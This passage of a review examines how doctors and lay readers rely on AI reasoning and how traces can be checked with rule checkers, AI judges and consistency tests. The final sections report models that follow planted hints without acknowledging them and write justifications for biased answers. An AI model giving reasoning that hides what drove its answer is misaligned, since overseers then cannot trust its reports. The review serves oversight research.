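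With the extra rating, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions. Agreement rose to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, which set out three lines of argument instead of one. So the reasoning made people more inclined to follow an AI they knew lacked important information, and its length made almost no difference. They had made their own decisions before they saw the reasoning, so they weren't simply using it to avoid thinking about the candidate.

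These percentages combine agreement with right and wrong recommendations, so they don't measure false acceptance. The evidence of harm comes from accuracy, which the personality rating improved by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 for those who saw extensive reasoning. Part of this difference may arise because reasoning had already modestly raised accuracy on the first 20 candidates, leaving less room to improve. The loss is therefore at most about three points, and most of the benefit of the private information remained.

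### Which errors people notice

Readers who check the reasoning will find some faults more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's moral verdict with its reasoning. The researchers started from sound explanations and damaged some by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error.

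About two-thirds of readers noticed contradictions (69.0%) and invented details (66.3%), but only 39.4% noticed a missing step. For comparison, 15.5% reported an error when the explanation was sound. A dose calculation with a missing step might have correct arithmetic but never compare the result with the maximum safe dose. Nothing in the text is false, so readers have to know which step should be there to notice that it is missing.

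Missing steps also seem to be common. The researchers classified 56–68% of explanations from six models as having omissions. Some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to write down, and participants may have excused some of the planted omissions for the same reason.

People who caught an error in the damaged explanations rated their trust in the model at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed it averaged 3.12, close to the 3.23 average for sound explanations. This suggests that readers trust the model less when they notice an error, though people who distrusted it from the start may have looked harder. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreeing with a verdict makes people less attentive.

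Tone also affected how often participants reported errors. They did so 50.4% of the time when the text used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and 40.5% of the time when it used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Their agreement and stated trust hardly changed. These two percentages seem to include the sound explanations, because the three damaged kinds alone would average about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as led participants to miss real errors.

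Layout can also affect how well people check reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people short solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats, some with a planted error. With plain step-by-step text, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported errors in only 7.7% of sound solutions. When the solution stated a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound solutions, yet this plan-first format was the most popular overall. Participants thought a format that splits a problem into smaller ones was best for locating errors. They located 90.5% of the errors with it, but it also produced the most false alarms, at 20.8%.

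These rates are a poor guide to how well people would spot errors in a real trace. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and the planted errors were wrong calculations or false premises, which are easier to spot than omissions. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, so a sound version could help reveal a faulty one. The sample for each format was small, and the 95.5% would be consistent with finding 21 of 22 errors. Lim and colleagues asked people to look for errors, which is different from deciding whether to accept an answer.

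### When explanations help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a harmful tendency on one task and a large benefit on another. Its original abstract described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without consistently making them more accurate. The revised paper dropped that framing.

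The claim of harm came from an experiment in which students worked out the missing panel of a pattern in picture puzzles. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. When it was wrong, students who saw a written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The original abstract said that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from AI errors. But each group had only 20 students, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). If the format made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large in about one in 18 experiments. The result therefore doesn't establish the harm, though it gives little reason to dismiss it.

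AI explanations helped students answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Students who saw the AI's answer with an explanation got 72.5% of questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 60% for the AI itself. Students given explanations followed the AI more often when it was right (89.2% against 62.5%) and found the correct answer more often when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%), but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

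A larger experiment with similar questions found no such benefit. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten LSAT-style problems with an AI that was right on half of them. People who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning trusted it more than those who saw only its answer but scored no better, and people who saw a full reasoning trace scored worse.

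The result for full traces is hard to interpret because that group used a smaller model than the other groups and had to press a button to see the final answer. The length of the trace may therefore not explain the group's lower scores. The result for summaries is easier to interpret because GPT-5 supplied the answers in both groups. It also comes from nearly 190 people per group instead of 20, which gives reason to doubt that the benefit in the smaller study is typical. However, the two studies used different kinds of text, and an explanation written to justify an answer may help a reader more than a summary of how a model worked through the problem.

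### Why people accept wrong answers

Some evidence suggests that people treat fluent reasoning as a sign that the answer is true. In the exam experiment, participants rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the traces, even though R1 had produced the traces on the way to its answers and a different model had written the explanations afterwards. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but correctly judged only 55.8% of answers. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and correctly judged 66.7%. Some participants may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so these figures don't prove that feeling they understood the AI's reasoning led them to accept its answer.

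Fernandes and colleagues similarly found that participants in every group overestimated their own scores, and that those who saw full traces did so the most. The overestimation was linked to how pleasant participants found the interaction, not to how much they trusted the AI. We would expect this if people mistake ease of reading for understanding.

Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the full traces in the exam experiment didn't make readers more likely to accept wrong answers. Most of the answers whose traces readers found unhelpful were wrong. Perhaps the traces behind wrong answers contained more hesitation and false starts, and readers noticed. A polished explanation that argues for the answer would remove those clues, which may be why one-sided explanations did worse.

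The effort of checking probably matters too, but the evidence is less direct. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's traces as harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries or post-hoc explanations. People in the film experiments made more effort when money was at stake, consulting the AI less and answering more accurately. But shorter reasoning did not reduce agreement in the hiring experiment, and none of these studies varied how much effort checking took while measuring false acceptance.

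The data best support a simpler explanation, that people often have no way to find out whether the answer is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant instructed to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Being able to question the assistant for up to five minutes about each problem didn't enable them to tell which kind they had.

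Results may also differ so much between tasks because readers can check some answers more easily than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so a good explanation can point the reader to the relevant sentence. Someone who has forgotten the colour of a football shirt can't recover it by thinking harder. A dose calculation is in between, because a nurse can redo the arithmetic from the page but needs a reference book for the maximum dose. Jones and colleagues helped their participants by revealing the right answer within minutes. In a hospital, the effects of a wrong dose may appear days later, when another nurse is on duty, and the person who accepted the model's advice may never hear of them.

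## What clinicians do with flawed reasoning

Doctors and nurses can often judge an AI's answer from their own knowledge, which the lay participants in the exam and film experiments could rarely do. Medicine also has the best trials of professionals who work with AI advice, so it is a good test case for high-stakes use. Physicians with AI usually score higher than physicians without it, but in several trials some abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's wrong one.

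### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the clearest experimental estimate in medicine comes from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that did not involve a language model.

Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

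| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to routine screening. The AI was simulated, nothing depended on the readings, and systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

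An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers without AI and 39% with an AI that failed to flag those cancers. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

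Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch bad AI advice, in a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even though it came with explanations, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). Regulators had hoped that clinicians would notice flaws in the explanations, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. However, the study used highlighted X-rays as explanations, and a reader can't follow an argument in those as she can in a written trace.

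### Written reasoning in radiology

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI help. The other three saw GPT-4's output, each in a different format: a bare answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

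Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They scored 7.2 points higher than those given only an answer and 9.7 points higher than those given a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors.

Their own figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support this. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

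| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list (first entry) | 65% | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those shown a bare answer whose brief explanation was also wrong. So the reasoning made them neither better nor worse at rejecting errors than a bare answer did. It looks protective only when compared with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so physicians stop looking for others.

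These rates also come from very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on five when it gave only an answer, so one unusually misleading image could shift either rate substantially.

The radiologists followed 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning steps were sound and 94.0% when the steps contained an error. Many of them may have recognised the condition from the image without needing the steps, but there is little sign that they used the steps to decide whether to trust the answer.

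GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned, so some of the 7.2-point advantage over the bare answer may come from better advice, not from clinicians reading the advice better. Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways, with different results. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally correct, reasoning no longer had a clear advantage. Accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the bare answer and 77.6% without AI. They also analyzed all 20 cases, adjusting statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the reasoning group still did better than the other two AI groups.

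Neither check is conclusive. The first makes a like-for-like comparison, but its percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and most radiologists got those right, so a difference would be hard to detect. The second uses all the data but can't fully account for some wrong diagnoses being more tempting than others. The gain over no AI is fairly secure for this set of cases, but the gain over a bare answer could be small or zero.

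### Measuring reliance where it matters

A physician who agrees with a model may have reached the same conclusion on her own. To tell whether the model influenced her, researchers can record her answer before she sees its advice and look only at cases where the outcome depends on whether she follows it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, which gave 736 decisions. After each answer, the physician saw the answer chosen by an AI system, CORA, and passages it had retrieved from guidelines and a textbook. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

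With CORA, the physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often the physician adopted the AI's answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her own answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

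| Starting point and outcome | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians who saw no support for CORA's wrong answer nearly always resisted it. Those who thought a passage supported it gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Only 17 of the 23 new errors followed wrong advice. In the other six, the physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also chosen, perhaps because a passage raised doubts.

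The difference between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is too large for chance alone to explain, but it doesn't show that the citations caused the errors, because nobody assigned supportive passages at random. The physicians rated each passage after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously. Some confusing questions may also have led physicians both to rate a passage generously and to change their minds. The comparison includes only 48 decisions, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%.

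Relying on a supportive citation was also sensible on average. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most physicians saw support, compared with 65.8% where they didn't. Support that is usually informative is hard to ignore in the few cases where it misleads. A cited passage could be about the right disease or drug but omit what was needed to establish the answer, and lay readers were also bad at spotting omissions in reasoning.

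The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the overall improvement may have come from a second look at the question. It also had no version without citations.

### Trials with deliberate errors

Good models rarely give wrong advice, so some researchers insert errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

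Physicians offered the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, they scored 14.0 points lower on diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points lower on the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. Half of the altered group's advice was sound, and some physicians never looked at it, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than these averages.

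The trial shows that these physicians could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It is sometimes taken as evidence that training doesn't work or that AI makes doctors worse, but it can't show either because it had no untrained group and no group without AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. Three models from different families provided the ratings used to set the light. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

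The traffic light gave physicians new evidence about which recommendations were wrong, as well as a reminder to be careful. The trial can't separate the effect of this evidence from that of the benchmark figure. The benefit would presumably shrink on cases that all the models get wrong.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, planted errors in the explanations without changing the recommended doses. Their system, which is not a language model, recommends an insulin dose and lists how much each factor, such as a blood glucose reading, raised or lowered it. Across 40 cases, eight clinicians' doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without the system, 1.01 when they saw the recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the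 explanation was too small to rule out chance.

In ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations so that they made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially among the four junior clinicians. So a bad explanation may do harm even when the AI's answer is unchanged. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may reflect clinicians sensibly feeling less confident after reading nonsense.

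*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, gives the clearest estimate of false acceptance. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). They therefore accepted about 83% of right recommendations, about 33 points above the rate for wrong ones. That gap is wider than any among the lay readers of exam answers, though the tasks were very different.

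### Experience and timing

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a written explanation from GPT-4V or one of two kinds of visual explanation. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and their accuracy was 21.5 percentage points higher with it. They did best with the prediction alone, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

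Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, whereas lay users became much less accurate. The physicians' result is less reassuring than it sounds because they got only 11.5% of diagnoses right, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Medical students who did the same task deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that experience protects.

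Physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, particularly if it came with a written explanation. That is a good reason to have clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when they came early and barely helped once physicians had formed a hypothesis. Early advice seems to have more influence, whether it is right or wrong.

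The clinician's answer can also influence the model's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which the model sometimes answered after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A clinician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down her diagnosis without showing it to the model.

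People and models make some of the same mistakes even when neither influences the other. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this overlap in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestion on screen and 38.8% with it hidden. The difference could be due to chance (p = .09), and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. But without the consultations where suggestions were hidden, all of the matching errors would have been attributed to the AI's influence.

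Seeing the outcome does not always correct mistaken trust in AI. In an experiment described in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Whatever their attitude to AI, most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them.

### When the help outweighs the harm

The trials conflict less than they appear to, because AI advice can correct many errors and create some new ones in the same group of physicians. The net effect depends partly on how often the model is wrong and how often the physician would have been right alone. The following calculation applies the two reliance rates from the CORA trial to 1,000 decisions, assuming that these rates stay the same and that the physician and the model err independently.

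| Physician right when alone | Model wrong | Errors corrected | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 189 | 5 |
| 70% | 10% | 174 | 25 |
| 70% | 30% | 135 | 74 |
| 95% | 2% | 32 | 7 |
| 95% | 10% | 29 | 34 |
| 95% | 30% | 23 | 101 |

At these rates, a physician who is right 70% of the time benefits from a model if it is wrong less than about 44% of the time. For a physician who is right 95% of the time, the threshold is about 9%. The same model can therefore help a general practitioner diagnose skin diseases but make a dermatologist less accurate. An error count also treats all errors as equally serious, but a model that prevents ten missed rashes and causes one missed melanoma may not be worth having.

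In the lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the displayed AI prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the prediction in 32 readings (0.6%), but improvements were more common. In the trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations were wrong. That design is useful for studying how people respond to errors, but it provides little evidence about the net effect of a good model.

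Clinicians and AI models don't make mistakes independently, because some cases are hard for both. The counts in the CORA trial imply that the physician and the AI were both wrong on 44 decisions, while about 27 would be expected if their errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues argue that a hospital should measure this overlap on its own cases, since a model can't correct clinicians' mistakes on cases it also gets wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy could differ greatly in how much their errors overlap with those of the clinicians.

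The balance also depends on whether the clinician can check the advice. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a particular spot that the clinician can inspect. In a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, even though radiologists had been easily misled in the mammography experiment. Checking a diagnosis for a complicated illness, by contrast, can take as much thought as making one. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024), 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians mostly failed to benefit from the better answers available to them. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis because neither trial varied how easily clinicians could check the advice.

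Later results with language models are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two trials. In one, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on decisions about patient care, although they took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

### Law and finance

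The reliance rates from these trials may not hold for lawyers or financial analysts. The experiments with law-school admission questions tested students and other lay participants, so their results are little help in predicting how a practising lawyer would handle a flawed argument in her own field. Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that chatbots invented, so some professionals skip even a check that takes minutes. These incidents don't give an error rate, because nobody counts the invented cases that lawyers caught.

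How hard the advice is to check probably matters in both law and lending. A lawyer can look up a cited case, but she may not notice that the model left out a later one that overruled it. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and will never learn whether an applicant he turned down would have repaid. A law firm or bank that wants to know how its staff respond to wrong advice could run the same kind of trial as the hospitals, using old cases with known answers and planting a few errors among the recommendations.

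## How to check a reasoning trace

The clinicians in those trials had to judge a model's advice while deciding what to do for a patient. Someone approving a system can check its traces beforehand, with more time and methods that don't depend on how convincing the text is. The strongest methods suit only a few kinds of task, so most organisations will need several.

### Proof checkers and exact calculation

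A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that takes a theorem and a proof written in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a proof with one invalid step fails however well it reads. But the program can't check whether the formal theorem matches the question people wanted answered. Someone has to translate that question into the formal language, and a valid proof of a mistranslated question will still pass. The translation takes skilled work and is hard to imagine for most questions about a patient, so people use proof checkers mainly for mathematics and critical software.

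Exact calculation has far more uses. A program can compute a child's dose from the weight and the dose per kilogram with very little computation. The errors it can catch depend on where it gets its numbers. The fine-tuned clinic model described earlier treated a weight of 20 kg as 20 pounds and recommended 136 mg. A program that rechecked only the model's written arithmetic would find no error, but one that took the weight and its unit from the patient's record would get 300 mg and expose the mistake. Neither program would detect the error if a nurse had recorded the wrong weight.

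### Rules that use the source records

A rule-based checker can compare more than numbers with the record. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) tested one on AI agents, which are models that take actions. These agents looked up test results and placed orders in a simulated health record. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. The checker applied fixed rules to each run. For example, the agent had to look up the relevant laboratory result before ordering a drug, and any value it reported had to match the record.

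The checker caught 71% of the errors. It found every wrong patient, every tenfold dose error and every skipped laboratory test, but only 70% of misreported values and 30% of wrong units. It found none of the 60 wrong codes for a test, drug or referral. A checker like this finds only the errors its rules cover. The false alarm rate in this test is unknown, because Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the correct runs.

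Most of the effort goes into writing rules for each task and connecting the program to the full record. Rules are good at finding missing steps, which people tend to overlook. The benchmark's standard grader checks answers and submitted orders, but not whether the agent looked up the laboratory result first, and it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped that step.

### Step-by-step review by an expert

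An expert who has the question, the trace and the records can catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for, such as applying a guideline that doesn't fit the patient. But experts also miss errors, and the radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning still followed 30% of its wrong diagnoses. Most lay readers failed to notice a missing step, and experts may miss one too. A reviewer can guard against both problems by writing down an answer and a list of the necessary steps before opening the trace. A written argument against the model's answer might also help, but the evidence is weak and comes from lay readers.

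This is the most expensive check. Traces can be so long that a hospital could have specialists review only a sample. With most leading commercial models, the specialists would see only summaries of the traces.

### Following the steps to the answer

An easier check is to cover the model's answer, work out what the written steps imply, and compare the two. If a trace correctly multiplies 20 by 15 to get 300 and then recommends 30 mg, a reader with no medical training can spot the mistake within seconds. The check also catches errors that a model corrects without saying so, as when the triangle's long side changed from 16 to 13. Barez and colleagues point out that readers can find such inconsistencies without access to the model's internals.

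The check misses errors that run consistently through the trace. If a model converts 44 pounds to kilograms by multiplying by 2.2 instead of dividing, its recommendation of 1,455 mg is wrong but still follows from its steps.

### Asking the question another way

Sometimes two reasoning traces each look sound alone, and the fault shows only when they are compared. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. In each pair, one answer had to be yes and the other no. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river.

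Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. In the paper's example, it reasoned correctly that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. It also answered no to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on similar questions, and that lean pointed to the wrong answer on the version it did worse on. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Occasional contradictions didn't count, so a user could see more of them than these figures suggest.

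The models may have contradicted themselves because they were biased towards an answer and then wrote a justification for it, or because the wording changed which facts they recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began. The cause matters less to someone approving a system, because at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong.

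The check needs no answer key or special access, and it takes one extra run per question. A hospital could ask the model whether a dose is above the maximum for a child, ask separately whether it is within the limit, and compare the answers. But if the model has learned the wrong maximum, its answers will be consistent and wrong.

### Review by another model

No expert has time to read every trace, but a second model can. How well an AI judge works depends heavily on the information it is given. Ghafouri had six open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, judge the correct and faulty runs. The table compares judges that received the same instructions but different information. The gap is how much more often they flagged a faulty run than its correct original.

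| What the judges saw | Gap when the error left the final answer unchanged | Gap when it changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −1 point | 0 points | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 points | 16 points | 39% |
| Also what the health record returned | 81 points | 68 points | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 59 points | 6% |

Giving the judges the record made them far more useful, but giving them the reasoning brought no overall gain and lowered their detection of misreported values by 18 points. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had wrongly passed a run as safe. In nine of them, the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run.

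This probably understates what reasoning can contribute. Ghafouri planted the errors in copies of correct runs, so in most cases the reasoning apparently came from an agent that hadn't made the mistake. The reasoning of an agent that actually made the mistake might contain more clues.

A majority vote of the six judges caught 87% of the errors, and adding the rule-based checker raised this to 97%. The two methods complemented each other well, since the judges caught all the wrong codes and wrong units. The results by type of error imply that the combination missed roughly one in five misreported values and no other errors.

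Adding more judges helped much less than adding rules, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. The overall gap rose only from 81 points for the best single judge to about 85 for all six combined. MedGemma 27B, a medical specialist model, was no safer a choice. It missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges caught all nine. When errors are rare, most warnings can be false alarms. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real.

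Judges do much worse when they have nothing to compare the text with. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, asked 15 models whether clinical notes contained an error. Each faulty note had a correct twin that differed by one sentence, and the models saw the two notes separately. Thirteen of the 15 models got both notes right less often than random guessing would, which is about 25% of the time. The models often quoted the faulty sentence as evidence but also flagged the correct twin.

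The usual scores can hide a model's inability to tell a faulty note from its correct version. F1, for example, combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. If half the notes in a test are faulty, a model that flags every note finds all the errors and is right half the time, which gives it an F1 of 0.67. A hospital that wants to use an AI judge should therefore test it on matched pairs of faulty and correct notes.

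### Testing whether a trace is faithful

It takes an experiment to catch the hypothetical model that copied 300 mg from a colleague's remark and wrote working to match. Because that working is valid, neither a calculation nor an expert would expose the copying.

The usual way to check a reasoning trace is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they look for any mention of the hint in the trace. In the best-known results, from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues.

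The other approach is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces off after each sentence and recorded the model's answer at that point. If the answer stops changing early, the model probably didn't need the later steps. A tester can also edit a step. If the trace gives the child's weight as 20 kg and the tester changes it to 30 kg, a model that uses its written steps should recommend 450 mg instead of 300 mg.

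Barez and colleagues describe two problems with such edits. A model may have several internal routes to the same answer, so deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" may not stop it from giving 12 as the square root of 144. The answer may also change only because the edited trace is so unlike the model's own writing. Testers also need to edit the raw trace, which isn't possible with most leading commercial models.

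### Hint tests on current models

Anthropic wrote in the documentation for several newer models that the hint test had stopped working because the models hardly used the hints any more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test in 2026 on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed some hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned them.

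The exact percentages are unreliable. Redwood could see only summaries of the newer commercial models' reasoning, so a model may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out. The scores also depend on which AI judge reads the traces. Claude 3 Opus gave DeepSeek R1's traces much lower faithfulness scores than Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same traces, and Redwood couldn't reproduce Anthropic's original figures for R1.

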